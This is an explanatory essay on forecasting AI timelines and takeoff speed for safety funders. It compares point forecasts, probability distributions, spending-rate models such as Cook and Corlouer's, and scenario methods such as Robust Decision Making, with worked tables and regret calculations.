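# Scenario planning and point forecasts for AI timelines and takeoff speed

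## What timelines, takeoff speed, forecasts and scenarios are

Forecasting and scenario planning are two ways of deciding what to do now when the result depends on an uncertain future. People who fund AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing great harm, need such methods because most of what they can buy takes time to work. A foundation can pay for tighter security at a company that trains large AI models and see the result within a year. It can build an organisation that tests new models for dangerous abilities, which might take five years to do this well. Or it can pay for doctoral places in a young academic field and wait fifteen years for results. Each of these is a *measure*, meaning anything a safety budget can buy, and with a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others. The right split depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for the spending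 to matter, and on how fast it improves from there.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would come from a loop in which AI systems do AI research that yields better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked and revised it. On one view, the loop produces years of progress in months or weeks. On another, progress speeds up a great deal but stays continuous and visible, over years. On a third, shortages of hardware, data or ideas slow progress,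 so that a decade or more separates AI that can do all AI research from AI far beyond human ability.

Definitions of "fast" and "slow" takeoff differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence: minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades or more is slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. Six months of runaway progress inside one laboratory would be moderate for Bostrom and probably fast for Christiano, since the economy would not have had time for a four-year doubling. Funders could reasonably call a takeoff fast if it lasts under a year and slow if it lasts several years, because only the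 slow one would leave time to respond with a new grant.

The date and the speed are separate questions. Suppose a foundation starts spending at the beginning of 2027 and AI matches human researchers in 2028. If takeoff is fast, the systems that matter most appear by 2029, at companies that already exist and with whatever security someone has already paid for, while the five-year testing organisation is still hiring. If takeoff is slow, that organisation opens while near-human systems are still the most advanced, so its staff can practise on them. If AI instead matches human researchers in 2045, every measure on the list has had time to finish, but speed still matters. After eighteen years of work on weaker systems, the people the foundation trained would have only a few months with the ones they were preparing for if takeoff is fast, whereas a slow takeoff would give researchers and governments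 years to notice and correct mistakes.

So AI that comes soon need not take off fast, as Sarma and colleagues point out, but people who expect it soon also tend to expect a fast takeoff. Those who think larger versions of today's systems will be enough usually also expect those systems to speed up research, and the RAND review groups the two opinions together.

### The arrival of what?

A timeline is hard to interpret unless its author says which event it predicts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many people would consider these much the same event. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in one place to the time it takes to put a capability to use and in another to the wording of the questions, and both may contribute.

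A superhuman AI researcher is another target, and it could come well before either of those because it needs no robots and no skill at nursing or plumbing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Transformative AI" is a broader term that usually means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whichever abilities produce that change.

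A forecast can concern the first existence of a capability, its wide use, or its measurable effect on society, and the gaps between these can be long. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster than wiring, and very capable AI might help with its own adoption. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The date that matters also depends on the policy. Security at a laboratory has to be ready when a dangerous system first exists there, perhaps long before the public hears of it, while help for displaced workers can be timed to changes in the labour market. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence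 (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) and how much warning they thought they had.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A *point forecast* is a prediction given as a single value, such as AGI in 2030. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster is or how much the forecast might change. For example, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who works there, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A *forecast distribution* spreads probability over all possible values, which for AI should include "never".

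A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with actors, causes and an order of events. It need not have a probability attached. A *scenario set* is several scenarios chosen together so that plans can be tested against each. The set need not cover every possibility, and writing three scenarios does not imply that each has a one-in-three chance. A *scenario forecast* is one detailed scenario that its authors offer as their best guess of what will happen, such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Every detail added to a scenario forecast is one more thing that can turn out wrong. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

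Even a full probability distribution can mislead when someone reduces it to one number. A hypothetical example is a distribution, made at the start of 2027, for the year in which AI first matches the best human AI researchers.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 9% | 13% |
| 2029 | 11% | 24% |
| 2030 | 9% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
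| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 21% | 72% |
| 2041–2050 (1% a year) | 10% | 82% |
| 2051–2060 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or *mode*, is 2029. The *median*, the year by which the chance passes one half, is 2033. The *80% interval*, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2028 to 2060. They differ this much because the distribution is skewed: arrival cannot come earlier than the present, but it can come very late. (There is no average year at all, since "never" has no date to put into the average.)

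The five-year testing organisation would be ready at the end of 2031. A planner who has heard only that 2029 is the most likely year will conclude that this is two years too late and drop it, while one who has heard only the median will think it is in time. The interval is consistent with both conclusions. The table gives the chance that each measure is ready before the AI arrives, which is 96% for the one-year measure, 60% for the five-year one and 27% for the fifteen-year one. Although 2029 is the most likely year, there is an 89% chance that the AI does not arrive then.

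This confusion happens in practice. Lifland told AXRP that the date in *AI 2027* was close to its authors' modal year, and by publication Kokotajlo's median was already somewhat later. When the group published a new model, the *Guardian*, two other British newspapers and the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with the new model's median-based date, which exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. In a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters called the comparison wrong but conceded that they had not displayed the matching figures very prominently. The RAND review reports that Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 but does not specify whether either date is a mode or a median.

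### Deep uncertainty

All of this assumes that someone can fill in the table. *Deep uncertainty* means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, also includes disagreement over which consequences matter and how much. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone playing accepts the same odds.

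AI fits the definition rather well. Informed people disagree about the odds of arrival by any given year. They also disagree about the model, including whether automated research would speed up progress or only sustain it as ideas get harder to find, and whether better testing would change what companies release. More data might settle some of these disagreements, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions.

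### Where scenario planning came from

Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst at RAND, began in the late 1940s to tell brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the management magazine strategy+business. A similar practice developed in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. It entered business through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which in the 1960s planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, describes how two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a 1967 exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, with scenarios reaching to the year 2000. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that managers could do nothing with the team's early scenarios at Shell, which merely put numbers on obvious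 unknowns, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and that the team had to go back and study what producers, consumers and companies each wanted. By 1972 the planners were describing a world in which the producing countries held back supply. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and prices rose sharply.

That story made the method famous, but it is an anecdote, not a test, and accounts of it conflict. Wack's article says the scenarios prepared Shell's management for the crisis, though not for its timing. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write that the company ignored the scenarios because a small group of planners had not involved enough of its leaders. Wilkinson and Kupers once worked at Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), they report that the managing directors had considered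 a comparable scenario, but they also say they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its rivals.

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, it would still be hard to tell whether scenarios helped Shell, because nobody knows what the company would have done without them. Too many other things influence how a decision turns out for the outcome to vindicate the method behind it, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) observe in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Scenarios are also hard to score. One of Shell's 1977 scenarios, "Carter Miracle", had President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restoring confidence. Shell's planners would fairly object that this cannot count as a miss because it was never a prediction, but by the same reasoning 1973 cannot count as a hit.

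### What is in dispute

Scenario planners have disagreed about probabilities from early on. Wilkinson and Kupers recount that the American school came to attach likelihoods to its scenarios, while Newland and Wack refused to and asked only that a scenario be plausible. Funders of AI safety also have to choose whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Few people defend planning on a single date, so the disagreement is over what to use instead. The RAND review advises against treating forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around".

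One answer is for the funder to estimate how much good each measure would do under each timeline, weight the results by each timeline's probability, and fund the measures with the highest expected benefit. This requires estimating *leverage*, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Early arrival might be less likely than late arrival and still deserve more of the money, if effort does more good in that case. The same arithmetic gives the *value of information*, which is how much better the funder could expect to do by learning a fact before choosing.

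Planners who use scenarios without probabilities look for a *robust strategy* instead of calculating a weighted total. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many scenarios, though it may be best in none. These planners often compare *regret*, the difference between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded. If training researchers does 4 units of good in the early, fast scenario and laboratory security would have done 10, a funder who chose training has a regret of 6 in that scenario. Planners also name *signposts*, observable events agreed in advance as reasons to reconsider the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

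It is doubtful that anyone can really do without probabilities. In a comment on *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argues that if you truly cannot rank the outcomes, you should give each of the *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n* and calculate as usual. But the answer then depends on how you divide the future into outcomes. If the outcomes are "before 2030" and "2030 or later, or never", early arrival gets a probability of one half. Splitting the later period in two lowers that to one third, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Still, a funder who spends nothing on early arrival has acted as if it hardly mattered, and somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Planners can also combine the approaches, for example by attaching rough odds to scenarios, or by adding some bets on particular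 timelines to a robust core of spending. Which approach serves a safety budget best depends largely on whether the odds anyone can now give for AI are good enough to be more useful than none.

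## The case for forecasting and spending by the odds

A safety budget implies beliefs about timing even if nobody has written them down. In the hypothetical distribution above, the five-year testing organisation has a 60% chance of being ready before AI matches the best human researchers, and the fifteen-year programme of doctoral places has a 27% chance. Suppose that neither does any good if it comes too late. A foundation that puts its next million dollars into doctoral places is then betting that, if ready in time, they would do at least about 2.2 times as much good as the testing organisation (60/27). It is making this bet even if its director says that nobody can know when AI will arrive. If the chances were 30% and 5%, the doctoral places would have to do at least six times as much good.

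People who favour forecasting conclude that the funder should make the bet openly by writing down its probabilities, so that colleagues can dispute them and new evidence can change them by a definite amount. Spending each dollar where its expected benefit is highest rarely means betting the whole budget on one date, because returns diminish. Suppose that quadrupling the money for a measure only doubles its benefit, and that the two measures would do equally well with equal money if both were ready in time. The best split is then 83% for the testing organisation and 17% for the doctoral places, even though the doctoral places will probably come too late.

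Spending by the odds requires only that a funder value a 60% chance of doing some good 2.2 times as much as a 27% chance of doing the same good. A funder can hold this view even though every grant depends on a single arrival date, which weakens the common defence that gains and losses average out over many decisions.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the more detailed public attempts to estimate the odds. It simulates AI research at a leading company. The forecasters run the simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges they find plausible, and the spread of results is their forecast distribution.

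The simulation starts with coding. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and uses those times to find an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, and the forecasters extend the trend to the length at which they think AI could replace all of a company's coders. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Going from a two-hour horizon, for example, to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes ten doublings, which is 55 months at the old pace and 40 at the new one. Requiring three years instead of one would add about six months at the new pace.

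The forecasters adjust the trend rather than simply extending it. Companies may run short of chips, electricity or investors, which would slow the trend, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. The forecasters also expect doublings to get easier at long horizons. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. To account for these effects, they convert the required horizon into *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. The simulation then gives the date when the company has enough.

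By August 2026 the forecasters had become unhappy with the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two more ways to set the required effective compute. Their favourite uses *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. He put the doubling time at five months, which gives an Automated Coder in about 21 months, in May 2028.

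The forecasters also extrapolate from revenue. In a crude version from the project's 2025 post, AI companies' revenue starts at about $20 billion a year and keeps growing roughly fourfold each year. It would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, when AI would account for most of the world economy. The forecasters admit there is something silly about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but they give it some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

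Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but all three feed into the same simulation and the same people chose the inputs. Each forecaster then used judgement to adjust the simulation's output. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
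|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecast of takeoff speed comes from the later stages of the simulation. Once AI does all the coding, a company can run experiments faster, but it still needs *research taste*, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI with the taste of the best human researcher would make human researchers unnecessary, and from then on AI would improve AI. Takeoff speed then depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months, and the total never exceeds 20 months, however many follow.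 If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years.

The model behind *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median ratio was 1.2 if only taste improves, though the doublings sped up in 38% of simulations. Takeoff is faster in the full simulation, where more chips and better coding also contribute. Lifland put a 30% chance on going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance on under three years. The simulation with his inputs had given 26% and 43%.

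In November 2026 the forecasters had to revise all of this. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A funder who had planned from the August distribution could replace it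 with the new one and see which grants no longer made sense.

### How fast to spend

Timelines can also determine how quickly a funder should spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined one funder who controlled all the money committed to AI risk by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. Each year this funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and invests the rest.

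The funder's *capital* grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. Cook, who chose the inputs, started it at $4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. *Research* is a stock of safety knowledge, skilled people and safe models. *Influence* is a stock of control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or laws. Spending adds to both stocks, but with diminishing returns. The amount added to research each year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending adds only 1.23 times as much. For influence the power is 0.2, and doubling the spending adds 1.15 times as much. Research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence fades faster, with a half-life of under three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

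Research and influence together make up *preparedness*, and having more of one partly compensates for having less of the other. An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into a chance of success. At the bottom of the curve extra preparation changes little, in the middle it changes a lot, and at the top there is little left to gain. The funder maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) · e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

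Here *p*(*t*) is the timeline forecast, the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AGI arrives then. The last factor discounts later years by 2% a year, mostly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless. So the funder takes the chance of success at each possible arrival date, weights it by how likely that date is, and adds up the results.

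The model can also include a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and immediately spends some of the remaining capital. Their main results leave this out. When they let the funder spend 10% of the capital in a final six months, *U* rose by 36%. The warning also made it best to spend more beforehand, which surprised them, possibly because in their inputs earlier research and influence make last-minute spending more effective.

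The best average share of capital to spend per year in 2022–2030 depended on the median date of AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Their figures for the hard problem with later timelines vary by a few points from passage to passage. The hard problem has both the highest and the lowest rate because of the S-curve. A funder who starts near the flat bottom of the curve and has little time must spend heavily to make progress, whereas one with decades to go can let the money grow first. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised *U* by 39% for a medium problem with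 a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard one with a 2050 median.

These results all depend on inputs from 2022. The $4 billion came from an estimate of the community's total wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model appeared. The shortest timeline Cook and Corlouer tried had a median of 2030. In a later addition, Cook replaced nearly all the fixed inputs with probability distributions, and the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. For a funder who could change the rate once, the best rates were about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He had run few simulations, so those figures are rough too.

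Michael Dickens reached lower spending rates with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is enough. If the funder has done enough when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things. The best spending rate never went above 5% a year. It peaked at 3% with a median AGI date around 2050, was 5% for the first decade with a median only ten years away, and was zero for fifty years with a median a century away.

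The models differ in many ways, but how they value leftover money probably explains most of the gap. Cook and Corlouer maximise only the chance of success, so money that remains after AGI is worth nothing in their model, which they list as a limitation. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption and recommended spending a much larger share each decade, in some conditions the entire budget. Comparing that draft with Dickens's published model gives better evidence than comparing the two published models, because the draft was otherwise mostly the same.

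The assumption can determine whether spending is worthwhile. Suppose a funder with $100 million can spend $10 million to raise the chance of safe AI from 80% to 82%. If only success counts, the money is well spent. If the funder instead wants to have as much as possible to give away in a world that survives, it is not, because 82% of $90 million is less than 80% of $100 million. Dickens measures the value of leftover money by its logarithm, which penalizes spending by a rich funder less than this example does, but the optimal plan still always keeps some money.

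The better assumption depends on what money can do after AGI. If AGI makes everyone rich, or changes the economy so much that existing wealth stops mattering, leftover money is worth little and the faster spending rates make sense. A foundation that also pays for malaria nets has another good use for its money today, so it should be slower to spend all of it on AI. The forecast matters in both models because shorter timelines call for faster spending.

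### Broad timelines

A funder who wants to use these models still has to choose a timeline, and experts disagree. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for spreading probability widely. His main reason is that well-informed people from different fields have reached very different answers. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that the others are almost certainly wrong, though any one of them may well understand the question better. Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

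A single-year forecast leaves out most of this uncertainty. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and finds a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprotected if AI came sooner and would miss the chance to use the extra time if it came later. Ord also thinks most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five. If the named year passes without incident, they may dismiss the forecaster and everyone who shares the same worries.

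For Ord, *hedging* means putting more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, more than 20% of the effort should go to work that will be useful by then. This still divides effort according to the odds, but allows for work having more effect if AI arrives early. Ord thinks governments and academics hedge far too little, but suspects that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival.

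Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, sell and write it and to wait for readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% cut often won't change which one comes first. Work on AI safety may also be worth more now, while few people do it, and Ord thinks this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. He would keep long projects in the portfolio, such as new research fields, doctorates and new organisations, but would want less work that depends on today's companies and politicians, because others may be in charge by 2035.

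A reader might accept the advice against single years but still ask how wide a range should be. The AI Futures Project starts from the same disagreement but draws a different lesson from it. Its forecasters say most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI, so they find deferring to experts less attractive than working out their own view. In practice, their approach is closer to the advice against single years than it sounds, since Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from 2027 to 2070.

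The book example also depends less on the width of the distribution than on how much of it falls in the next five years. If the chance of arrival in that time were 60%, the book would keep 40% of its value instead of 80%, and many authors should do something else. The news of November 2026 moved several people toward shorter timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but also that many sceptics remained. So there is still enough disagreement for Ord's argument to apply, although a mixture of expert views would now put more weight on the next few years than when he wrote.

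### Pricing a six-week delay

A forecasting model can also estimate the effect of a particular measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies need to slow down enough to stay safe. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

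The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters consider a slight underestimate, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The effect is small because only the training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with help from their existing models, and use what they find when the run begins.

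Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait again. It doesn't last years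 because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

Someone who wants to gain time could use these estimates to choose which policy to campaign for, since the 14-day wait gains several times as much as the pretraining delay. But Amodei's stated reason for the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The estimate leaves out the possibility that six weeks of work would prevent a theft, which could matter far more than two or three days. It also assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, in which case even an estimate of two days would be too high.

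### The guesses behind the numbers

Critics object that such precise figures can hide guesses, and many of the inputs are indeed guesses. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive. Cook thought about each of his roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

Even inputs supported by data can be very uncertain. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding, but a METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an internal Anthropic survey had an average of 4 times. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's employees probably overrate the help they get. If nothing else in the simple calculation changes, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2029 with a current speedup of 1.2 times and in about September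 2027 with one of 4 times.

An even more important input to the full AI Futures Model is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that this input, one of 33 in the model at the time, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could determine its value, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined.

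Supporters of forecasting reply that Kwa could find the problem because the forecasters had published the input. A director who goes by instinct also has a view on whether progress will speed up, but nobody can look it up and test it. Six months after Kwa's note, the forecasters added coding uplift, partly because of the problem Kwa had found.

Kwa also checked whether the result holds without the doubtful input. His own eight-input model leaves out the time horizon and works from the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, people have only the other half left and research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Faster research makes the software more efficient, which lets AI take over more tasks. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032, although Kwa had deliberately made several assumptions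 that slow progress. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls "educated guesses". Some of them came from other timeline models, so both models could easily contain the same mistake.

It also helps to ask whether a forecast changes any decision. If the director choosing between doctoral places and the testing organisation thinks the places would do four times as much good when ready in time, she should fund them at chances of 27% and 60%, and the testing organisation at chances of 5% and 30%. Her choice depends on the forecast, so she has reason to pay for a better one. If she thinks the places would do ten times as much good, she can fund them in both cases and stop worrying about the date.

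This only works if the truth lies within the range she tries. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred three months later, and they could not say with any confidence where the model had gone wrong. Forecasters can allow for mistakes they haven't found, but they have to guess which way to adjust. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for unknown errors in the model. Since then, the big surprises have come from AI moving faster than he expected.

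## The case for planning against many scenarios

A planner who doubted the AI Futures Model in August 2026 could have asked which of her grants would be wasted if AI research sped up far more than the model predicted. The five-year testing organisation would probably open too late, but better security at AI companies would still be worth having. She could have worked this out without estimating how likely the acceleration was. People who favour scenarios think planning should start by looking for futures in which a plan fails. They ask how likely those futures are only if the answer would change what they do.

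Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the more usual procedure *predict-then-act*. Analysts turn the evidence into a best estimate of the future and recommend whatever works best if that estimate is right. This works when predictions are accurate and undisputed, but otherwise it tends to end in gridlock or overconfidence. Suppose one trustee of a foundation expects AI to match the best human researchers by 2029 and another doesn't expect it before 2045. They could keep debating the forecast and never decide on grants, or one could win the argument and leave the foundation with no plan that works if the other was right.

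More discussion may not help the trustees much. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, cites a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) debated the risk of human extinction from AI. They had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words over several months, but their estimates did not converge. Lempert (2025) adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysts who lead with predictions in such conditions can lose the public's trust, because some surprises are certain.

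### Robust Decision Making

*Robust Decision Making* (RDM), a method from RAND, reverses the usual order of predicting first and then choosing a plan. Lempert (2019) describes it as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions.

In RDM, planners begin by listing the uncertainties they cannot control, the options open to them, the relationships that connect options to results, and the goals for judging those results. The relationships usually take the form of a computer model. Analysts run each option through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, whereas a forecaster would use a best guess for each uncertainty. They then use statistics to find what the failures have in common. The planners revise the option to address those failures and run it again. When further changes are no longer worth the effort, they compare the remaining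 options.

Lempert's group did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases. The analysts had varied six uncertainties, but a combination of just three explained the failures. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of it reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan would probably be all right.

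The analysts then kept the same first steps but added a rule that the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set size. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version and also decided to recycle more water and store more from wet years, which reduced them to 25. A longer list of improvements would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan, presumably because nobody had asked them to accept a climate forecast first.

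These figures come from a simulation and from the method's developers. They show that the revised plan survives more of the modelled futures, not that the region ended up with more water. Failure in 120 of 200 cases also doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the cases cover a range of assumptions and nobody estimated how likely each one was.

### Decision rules without probabilities

After all these runs, someone still has to choose among the options. Suppose a foundation has one large grant to make and estimates how many units of good the grant would do in each of four scenarios. The numbers are invented.

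| Grant | Early, fast takeoff | Early, slow takeoff | Late, fast takeoff | Late, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory security | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Testing organisation | 2 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Doctoral places | 1 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Write *V*(*a*, *s*) for the good that grant *a* does in scenario *s*. In symbols, the regret of choosing *a* is:

*R*(*a*, *s*) = max<sub>*b*</sub> *V*(*b*, *s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)

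Under the *minimax regret* rule, the foundation picks the grant whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it minimises max<sub>*s*</sub> *R*(*a*, *s*). The testing organisation has regrets of 8, 0, 1 and 6. Its largest is 8, compared with 11 for security and 9 for doctoral places, so the foundation funds the testing organisation.

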